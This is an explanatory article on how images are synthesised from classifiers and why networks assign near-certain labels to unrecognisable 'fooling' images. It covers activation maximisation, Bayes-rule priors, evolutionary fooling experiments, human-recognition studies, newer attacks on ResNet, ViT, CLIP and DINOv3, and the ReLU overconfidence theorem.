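# Discriminative and generative priors in image synthesis, and why classifiers are easily fooled

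## How an image is made from a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Researchers can use a trained classifier to make pictures. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels a little at a time until the network assigns a probability close to one to a chosen label, such as "jaguar". The result often doesn't look like a jaguar. It may be filled with dark rosettes on yellow, with no head, legs or body.

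The technique is called activation maximisation, or feature visualisation when the aim is to learn what a unit inside the network detects. The jaguar example comes from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues. They used it to illustrate a common explanation for such pictures, which is that a network can learn to recognise the animal by its unusual spots and ignore its four legs. They doubted that this explanation was complete.

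### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. The network that Yosinski and colleagues studied takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers in total. It is a close copy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and was trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The software subtracts the average training image from each image before it enters the network, so an input of all zeros represents that average.

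Layer after layer of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions turns these numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each class. The scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill with the subtitle *How neural networks build up their understanding of images*, describes a logit as the evidence for a class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

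$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(l_c)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the label and $l_c$ the logit of class $c$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one.

Suppose there were only three classes, jaguar, leopard and teapot, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the jaguar's logit rises to 5, its probability rises to about 98%. If the jaguar's logit stays at 2 and the other two each fall by 3, its probability is the same, because only the differences between logits matter. A high probability can therefore reflect a lot of evidence for jaguars or very little for anything else.

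The probabilities also sum to one whatever the input, and the standard ImageNet classifier has no output for "none of these". Yosinski and colleagues saw the effect of this when they pointed a webcam at a person with none of the 1,000 classes in view. No label scored high, but the probabilities shifted considerably with camera noise alone.

A model of this kind is *discriminative*. It represents $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not how likely the image is. A *generative* model represents the probability of the images themselves, $p(x)$, or of images and labels together, $p(x,y)$. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) suggested that a system that also modeled $p(x)$ could discount a confident label on a very improbable image. They could not test the idea on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not scale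 to images of that size.

### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation changes an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. This is possible because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how an output would change with each weight, can also compute how it would change with each pixel.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They had considered simply collecting the training images that excite a given unit most, but that left them to decide how many to keep and to guess which part of each image mattered. So they searched among all possible images instead:

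1. Fill an image with random pixel values, each between 0 and 1.
2. Run it through the network and read off the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if the pixel's value went up.
4. Move all the pixels a small step along the gradient.
5. Rescale the image to the average norm (roughly, the overall contrast) of the training images, and return to step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

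The rescaling limits the image's contrast. A unit in the first layer responds linearly to its input, so without this limit a search could raise the unit's activation indefinitely by increasing the contrast.

These networks were small and were trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. The targets were hidden units. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, since the search could have had several peaks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still presents the same objective and gradient step, though without the fixed norm.

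Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the classes of an ImageNet classifier. They held the weights fixed, started from the zero image and looked for an image $x$ that maximises

$$l_c(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

and at the end they added the average training image back in. The second term penalises large pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The pictures contained fragments that people could make out, such as dog faces and fox ears.

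Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit of a class rather than its probability because, as the three-class example showed, a search can raise the probability just by lowering the logits of the other classes. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less visually striking.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, suspected a different culprit. The gradient of a probability equals the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability itself. With 1,000 classes that probability may start out near one thousandth, so the first steps are tiny. Taking the logarithm removes the multiplier and keeps the rivals:

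$$\frac{\partial \log p(y=c\mid x)}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial l_c}{\partial x}-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\frac{\partial l_j}{\partial x}$$

They found that maximising the logarithm of the probability worked well, which counts against blaming the rival classes. This evidence is not conclusive, because their experiments used learned image priors, and the Distill article holds that very strong regularisation with a generative model fixes the problem with probabilities anyway. Tiny first steps do not necessarily make the optimisation fail either, since the 2014 experiments maximised the plain probability and quickly passed 99.99%. The logarithm is now a normal choice for class outputs. *DEXTER* (2025), which generates its images with a diffusion model, maximises it.

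The choice between maximising a class's logit and its log-probability affects what appears in the image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of two similar antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly too, while maximising the log-probability favours features that distinguish the two. By the same reasoning, a jaguar's logit might rise with anything cat-like, while its log-probability would depend more on the markings that separate jaguars from leopards.

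### What Bayes' rule adds

The searches so far ask which image most raises a score for "jaguar". Someone who wants a picture of a jaguar is after something else, namely an image that is probable among images of jaguars, $p(x\mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects the two. The joint probability of an image and a label factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

and dividing by $p(y)$ and taking logarithms gives

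$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$$

The term $\log p(x)$ is high for any plausible image, whatever it shows. It is high for a photograph of a teapot and very low for television static. The term $\log p(y\mid x)$ takes the image as given and is high if the label "jaguar" fits it better than the other labels do. The last term, $\log p(y)$, reflects how common jaguars are. It doesn't depend on the pixels, so the search can ignore it.

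The class term is the logarithm of a probability, so it cannot exceed zero. A sheet of rosettes that has reached 99% already scores about −0.01, so adding a head and four legs can raise the term by at most about 0.01. Nearly all further pressure towards a whole animal has to come from $p(x)$. A logit has no upper limit, but more spots may raise it as readily as legs would.

Rearranging the equation shows something less obvious:

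$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)+\log p(y)$$

Here $\log p(x)$ carries a minus sign, so a search that maximizes only the class probability can raise it by making the image *less* probable in general, as long as the image's probability falls less among jaguars than among everything else. Discriminative cues, which are features more common in one class than in the others, can have this effect.

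Erhan and colleagues had already used Bayes' rule in this way in 2009. One of their networks was a deep belief network, a generative model, so they could draw sample images for a unit as well as maximise its activation. They showed that the two methods agree if the images that activate a unit cluster tightly around a single picture. They thought it was easy to imagine cases where this condition fails, and it seems to have failed in their experiments. The samples could look like training examples, while the images made by maximising activation looked more like parts of images.

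"Discriminative prior" is therefore a loose expression. In the equation for $\log p(x\mid y)$, the classifier supplies $p(y\mid x)$, which is a distribution over labels. Only $p(x)$ is a prior over images. It represents anything in the search that favours some images over others regardless of their class. The 2016 paper calls $p(x)$ the prior and the classifier the condition.

### The three-part update

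Nguyen and colleagues turned the equation into a rule for changing an image step by step:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\nabla_x\log p(x_t)+\epsilon_2\nabla_x\log p(y=c\mid x_t)+\epsilon_3 z_t$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $z_t$ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The term with $\epsilon_1$ makes the current image $x_t$ look more like a generic image of any class. The term with $\epsilon_2$ increases the classifier's confidence that the image belongs to the chosen class $c$. The last term adds a little noise so that repeated runs produce different images.

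The rule adapts a standard sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. The original algorithm accepts or rejects the new image after each step, using a test that requires the value of $p(x)$, which is rarely available. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the test and accepted every step, which makes the sampling only approximate. The simplified rule needs only the gradient of $\log p(x)$, known as the score, which a network trained to remove noise from images can estimate.

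Bayes' rule, applied strictly, would give the first two terms equal weight. Nguyen and colleagues let the weights differ because it worked better, so their images come from a deliberately reweighted version of the equation. When $\epsilon_1$ was too large, the samples became more generic and less representative of the class.

The earlier methods drop out as special cases. A search with no image prior has weights $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_3)=(0,1,0)$, which amounts to treating every possible arrangement of pixels as equally likely. The penalty on large pixel values corresponds to $(\lambda,1,0)$ with a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. The gradient of that prior's logarithm points straight back to the centre, so each step shrinks the image slightly:

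$$x_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,x_t+\nabla_x\log p(y=c\mid x_t)$$

As a model of photographs this is very crude. It rates a faint grey blur above any sharp picture of an animal.

People who search directly in pixels still have to add something to stand in for $p(x)$ in the update. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, reports that a search without this often yields fine-grained artefacts. To supply it, *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing a network's internal features, penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image at every step.

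### Fooling images and adversarial examples

Without a good image prior, gradient ascent can go wrong by producing fooling images or adversarial examples, which are easy to confuse. A *fooling image* is unrecognisable to people, but a classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence. The search usually starts from noise or a blank image and may change it by any amount. An *adversarial example* starts as a natural image that the classifier labels correctly, and the search changes the label by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Nguyen and colleagues cite an example from 2013 work by Christian Szegedy and others, in which a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a lion as a library.

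The 2016 paper traces both adversarial examples and fooling images to the same setting, $(0,1,0)$. An adversarial example is just across a decision boundary from a real photograph, while a fooling image can be far from any photograph, deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to a class. Fooling images should therefore be easier to reject using a model of $p(x)$, since the altered lion still looks like an ordinary picture of a lion. Fooling images are also more relevant to the jaguar, because the altered lion had its legs and mane from the start and so reveals little about whether a search through the classifier would have produced them.

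The animal may be missing because a classifier trained on labels doesn't learn whole-object structure, in which case no search could recover the legs from it. Yosinski and colleagues proposed instead that the classifier does learn some of that structure, but the image priors were too weak to reveal it.

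## Images that classifiers label with certainty and people cannot recognise

Most later work on fooling images goes back to the experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that a network would assign to each of its classes with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results looked like television static or abstract patterns, and the network's confidence in its labels was often above 99%.

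"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used two networks. One was a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. The other was LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images, and misclassified fewer than 1% of digits.

### Breeding images

Gradient ascent produced some of the images, but most came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, so it also works when the weights are unavailable and gradients can't be computed.

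Nguyen and colleagues chose a variant called MAP-Elites, which searches for all the classes at once. It stores the best image found so far for every class (1,000 images in the case of ImageNet) and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the changed image through the network and read off the probability of every class.
4. Wherever the changed image scores higher than the stored one for a class, store it instead.

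The best "teapot" so far can therefore give rise to the best "lampshade", even if the change made it a worse teapot.

The kind of random change the program can make depends on how it represents an image. With the *direct encoding*, the program stores a hue, a saturation and a brightness for each pixel of a 256-by-256 image, almost 200,000 numbers, and changes each number independently. The search starts from random noise, and the results still look like noise because nothing links a pixel to its neighbours.

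The *indirect encoding* uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The program draws an image by running the network once for every pixel. The network's units compute simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, which makes the image symmetrical. A sine of the vertical coordinate makes the image repeat from top to bottom. Random changes add units or alter connections, and a single change can affect the whole image. A CPPN therefore acts as a weak image prior, favouring regular, repetitive images whatever their class.

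CPPNs can draw images that both people and AlexNet recognise. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and arrived at pictures of recognisable objects. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often fitted the title that the breeder had chosen. An automatic search may not find such images, however. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a study that rebuilt Picbreeder, recounts that evolution failed to recreate known Picbreeder images even when matching them was its only goal. Searches that maintain a diverse collection of images, as MAP-Elites does, did somewhat better.

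### Confidence on digits and photographs

With the direct encoding, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find images that LeNet labelled as each digit with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like handwritten digits. With CPPNs, it took only a few generations. The CPPN images had more visible structure. Those labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

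MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet had overfitted and that a network trained on the far larger ImageNet would be harder to fool. Results with the direct encoding seemed to support this. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With CPPNs, however, the median reached 88.11% after just 5,000 generations, and many images exceeded 99.99%.

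For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. The median was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for the photographs that the network labelled correctly. A typical CPPN image scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph, so rejecting low-confidence images would not filter out such images.

The search did worst on dogs and cats, which have far more classes in ImageNet than cars do, for example. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have overfitted dogs and cats less because it has seen more of them. The softmax may also be responsible, because an image confidently labelled "Japanese spaniel" has to score high for that breed and low for the very similar Blenheim spaniel. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't separate them.

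Gradient ascent, the third way of making fooling images, started from the average training image plus faint noise. Most of the results were unrecognisable, though they had blurry features of the class, and they looked quite different from both kinds of evolved image. A penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognise and lowered average confidence from 99.99% to 98.6%. When Nguyen and colleagues also blurred the image more heavily at each step, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some pictures became clearer.

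### The cues in the images

Someone who knows the label of a CPPN image can often see why the network assigned it. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only had to produce features that set a class apart, and they connect this to the difference between discriminative and generative models.

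Different runs produced different high-scoring patterns for the same classes. Within a single run, related classes often ended up with similar images, so that one type of pattern scored high for three kinds of lizard and another for three kinds of toy dog.

Many of the images repeat one element many times. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so it might not have affected the score. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the edited images through the network again. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, which means the extra copies had raised the network's confidence in the class.

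They inferred that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. If a network had learned the structure of a whole fox, they argued, it should be less confident about an image with many pairs of fox ears. The result supports a narrower claim, that the network doesn't penalise extra parts much in images of this kind. The experiment did not compare the repeated parts with a properly assembled animal.

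### Do the images fool other networks?

Fooling images often work on more than one network, which suggests that they don't depend only on the accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 CPPN images for each, and tested each set on the other network. On average, both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images.

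The confidence transferred between the networks much less well than the label. Both networks gave the same top label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. Where the labels matched, the network used in the search was nearly always more confident. Two copies of LeNet agreed on the label less often, for 46.0% of the images, but 27.3% of the images scored at least 99% on both.

Agreement dropped further between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, these rates are still far above chance. The images therefore contain some cues that several networks share, but they are also substantially tuned to one network, and this tuning accounts for much of the extreme confidence.

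A search can also target several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximise the average confidence of three architectures. After 4,000 generations the median was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had images at 90% or more. For the average to reach 90%, each network's confidence must have been at least 70%, so these images fooled all three.

### Retraining with a "fooling" class

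Nguyen and colleagues tried to make MNIST classifiers harder to fool by training them on fooling images. They added CPPN images that had fooled the first network to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a second network, and evolved new images to fool it. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

It didn't help. The median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

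On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence for fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network was as accurate on ordinary photographs as before. The new class contained 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and without this over-representation the retraining did not prevent fooling.

The fall to 11.7% is also weaker evidence about fooling images in general than it might seem. Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained network 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, unlike any CPPN images in its training set, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned the general look of CPPN images and rejected these pictures for their style, even though people could recognise them. The second search also used CPPNs, so the network could detect its encoding. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the contrast with MNIST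 arises because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

### Can people really not recognise them?

Nguyen and colleagues described the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) did so in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asking people to guess which label a machine had given to each of 48 CPPN images. When the alternative was a random label from the same set, participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image the network labelled "bagel".

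In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of them chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. The result was similar when the researchers did not mention a machine and asked people what they saw.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much less agreement than the 88% suggests. The 88% is the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which took only two matches in 48 images. They calculated that blindfolded participants would have shown 45% agreement by the same measure. The average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, where guessing would give 2%, and none of the 335 participants agreed on half of them. Much of the agreement came from a few images that look like their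 labels, such as the chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments to test what people relied on. For an image of a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could plausibly involve such a curve. Across ten images chosen in this way, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With random alternatives, agreement was 49.8%. The researchers had picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is close to a worst case. The network, however, had chosen among 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

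People's agreement with classifiers on images that look like static depends on how the images were made. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement on eight directly encoded images, some of which have a small object-like patch near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18, a later convolutional network, and people performed at chance on every one.

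Another test used 20 images that each fooled at least nine of ten networks, and the networks mostly gave each image the same label. People agreed with the networks no more often than they had on the earlier images, and when the alternative labels were plausible, they chose the networks' label less often than chance. Different networks can evidently share cues that people don't use.

The two groups disagree less about the images than about what the results imply for theories of human vision. Zhou and Firestone concede that their participants probably didn't recognise most of the objects in the ordinary sense, which means identifying them without a list of labels to choose from. In most CPPN images, people seem able to pick up hints, such as a colour or a curve, that narrow down the options but don't identify the object.

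### Newer classifiers

AlexNet is obsolete, but later networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks. These were ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how they relate to each other. They ran the searches first at their original length and then for much longer.

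They also introduced a far simpler search called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number and keeps the change if the probability of the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the number of images tested per class in brackets.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
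| CPPN (2,000) | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN (50,000) | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct encoding (8,000) | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding (50,000) | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF (50,000) | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

In the AlexNet column, the direct encoding again did badly at the original search length, with a median close to the 21.59% of the first experiment. With about six times as many trials, it reached 99.9%. Static had seemed much less effective than CPPN patterns on ImageNet mainly because the search had stopped too early.

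Newer architectures were not reliably harder to fool. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet with both of the older methods in the long runs, but the vision transformer was by far the easiest to fool with static. SPOOF worked on all three after changing between 1% and 4% of the pixels, so its images are almost entirely black with a scattering of coloured dots. Mean confidence in SPOOF's images was below the median on AlexNet (75%) and ResNet-50 (80%) because the method did poorly on a minority of classes. On the transformer, the mean was 99.4%.

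Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with an added class for fooling images, with little success. CPPN images still reached median confidences of 84% on AlexNet, 60% on ResNet-50 and 75% on the transformer. The only large improvement was on ResNet-50, where the median for directly encoded images fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. With three times as many trials, SPOOF again exceeded 97% on every network.

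This does not contradict the earlier fall to 11.7%, because the procedures differed. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network, which took about ten days. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so each network had to pick out the fooling images using features it had learned for other purposes.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters images so that they become hard to recognise while the classifier keeps its answer. The classifier ResNet-152 kept 100% accuracy on altered ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and was used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to 33%, compared with 10% for guessing. CLIP's accuracy was 61% with an equal amount of random noise, so the alterations removed more recognisable content than noise did. However, CLIP is only a rough substitute for people, and its 33% accuracy suggests that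 part of the object often remained recognisable.

### Models that compare images with text

Many current systems use a vision model that has no fixed list of classes. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and software can label an image by finding the caption with the most similar embedding. DINOv3, a model from 2025, learned from images alone, and software compares the embedding it produces for one image with those of other images.

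Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, applied the dot-by-dot search to both, this time starting from a white image. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the targets were 1,000 captions of the form "a photo of a ...", each naming an ImageNet class. In 94.1% of cases the finished image matched its target caption better than it matched any of the other 999, although the search had changed only about 0.3% of the colour values. On average, these near-blank images matched the caption better than real photographs of the object did.

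For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs from one class, and the search put the right class first in 85.8% of cases. The rate was 96.5% for a smaller version of the model and 72.5% for a larger one. The same number of random dots had almost no effect on either CLIP or DINOv3.

The dot images are extremely specific to one model. Those made for OpenCLIP matched their target in DINOv3 only 0.6% of the time, and even between two versions of OpenCLIP with different patch sizes the rate was at most 1.1%. CPPN images had kept their label across architectures in roughly a fifth of cases. The models and methods are too different for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that a pattern of orange shapes on blue would transfer between networks better than a few hundred scattered dots. Mild JPEG compression or a slight crop also usually spoils the match. An attacker would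 therefore need to know which model a system uses and get the exact file to it.

*FoCLIP* (2025) describes a less extreme method that raises images' CLIP similarity to a chosen text by 27.3% on average while leaving them looking normal. Converting these images to greyscale cut the score by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so colour must have accounted for much of the increase. A detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate.

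*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* provides some indirect evidence about whether multimodal language models can be fooled too. Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with these models. At each step a model saw 15 CPPN images and chose the parents of the next generation, and after 20 generations it published one image with a title. When the researchers assigned the models more personalities, the collection became more varied, but "nondescript, noisy, and potentially adversarial images" also spread through it. The models chose images according to their own preferences, and the search did not try to maximise their confidence in any particular label, so the experiment can't establish how easily a search that did so would fool them.

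## Why certainty extends far beyond the training images

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for their fooling images is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs into classes, including the parts that contain no photographs. An image made of 154,587 numbers is a point in a space with 154,587 dimensions, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. The region the classifier assigns to "starfish" can therefore be much larger than the part where photographs of starfish lie. An image in that region that is far from the boundary with any other class can get a very confident label without looking like a starfish.

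They did not test this directly, but a case simple enough to solve exactly shows how it can happen.

### A perfect classifier with the same problem

Suppose each "image" is a single number $x$, and there are two equally common classes. Values in the negative class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and values in the positive class follow one with mean +1 and variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

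$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +)}{p(x\mid -)}=-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(x+1)^2}{2}=2x$$

The best possible classifier has logit $2x$, so the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. The table compares this probability with how common such values of $x$ are within the positive class.

| $x$ | Probability of the positive class | Density of the positive class, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
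| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000000000000003 |

The classifier's certainty increases away from the data and is highest where there are none. In a training set of 1.3 million points, the size of ImageNet, about 20 would lie beyond 5 and almost certainly none beyond 10.

A value of 10 is extremely unlikely in either class, but it is about 485 million times likelier in the positive class than in the negative one. This classifier is therefore right to be nearly certain, if the value must have come from one of the two. But $p(y\mid x)$ depends only on the ratio between the densities, so it doesn't show that both are tiny.

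The best classifier's answer far from the data also depends heavily on the tails of the distributions. If the negative class had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the best classifier would still give the positive class a probability of 77% at $x=1$, but at $x=10$ it would be almost certain of the *negative* class. A real classifier has to extrapolate to points that far away from its training images.

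### Linear behaviour in neural networks

The logit $2x$ is a straight line, so it keeps rising however far $x$ moves from the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks behave in much the same way.

A linear classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its $n$ pixel values. Someone can raise the score by shifting each value by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon mn$, so the total change grows with the number of pixel values even though each one barely changes. With 154,587 values and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score rises by about $606m$. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically change the score by only about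 $1.5m$ if the weights are similar in size.

Engineers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are nonlinear. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten "4" along a single direction and plotted the ten logits of a network trained on MNIST. The logits followed nearly straight lines for long stretches, and the predictions became more extreme as the input moved further out.

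They then fed 10,000 samples of random noise into several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network in the table uses piecewise linear units, much like ReLUs. The radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by how close it is to stored points.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
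|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

Even the linear classifier had this problem, so depth isn't necessary for it. But the noise was an unusually hard test, because its values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and about two thirds of them fell outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST pixels.

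Some classes covered much larger regions than others. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network labelled about half of its false positives "frog" and none "airplane". A single step along the gradient still usually reached a chosen class, with an average success rate of 75.3% per attempt, but only 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that fooling a network did not require tens of thousands of generations of evolution, except perhaps on ImageNet. They attributed the elaborate patterns in the evolved images to the way the search encoded them.

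Their linear account has been disputed as an explanation of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes an artificial pair of image classes that a linear classifier separates without having any adversarial examples. For these classes, the usual procedure for making adversarial examples produces real members of the other class, so linearity can't be sufficient to cause them.

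Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that a network is roughly linear between an image and its adversarial counterpart. They computed the exact points along a line where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The adversarial direction crossed many pieces, and on MNIST their median density was 1.36 times that along a random direction. The slope along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average.

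These findings are evidence against a simple linear explanation of how classifiers behave near real images. They are less relevant to fooling images, which can be far from any photograph, where a different argument applies.

### A theorem about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network almost always becomes arbitrarily certain if an input moves far enough from the origin. Such a network cuts its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function plus a constant:

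$$l_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k$$

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are

$$l_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ outscores every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches one as $\alpha$ increases.

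The proof assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region, because the lead between them would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hard to imagine in a normally trained network. The result holds for "almost any" input, which excludes exact ties. It covers convolutional and residual networks and the usual kinds of pooling. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only increases the distance at which it becomes certain.

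More training data of the same kind would not remove these outer regions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that they extend indefinitely because no training data lie beyond them to create further boundaries. In its example, small ReLU networks learned the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. More training points reduced the error inside that range by almost an order of magnitude by putting the bends in the network's output in better places, but the number of bends hardly changed.

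An RBF network behaves differently because each of its logits is a sum of bumps centred on training points. At inputs far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal. In the two-class example, such a network would give each class a probability close to 50% at $x=10$. That is a worse estimate of $p(y\mid x)$ than the perfect classifier's near-certainty, but a much better warning that something is wrong with the input. RBF networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions to fit the training data well, so RBF networks have not replaced ReLU networks.

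### What the theorem leaves out

Pixel brightness is limited, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. To examine how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled values to the permitted range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the dataset, still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about 88% of the values in a noise image at maximum brightness. The clipped images are valid inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the high confidence observed in these experiments.

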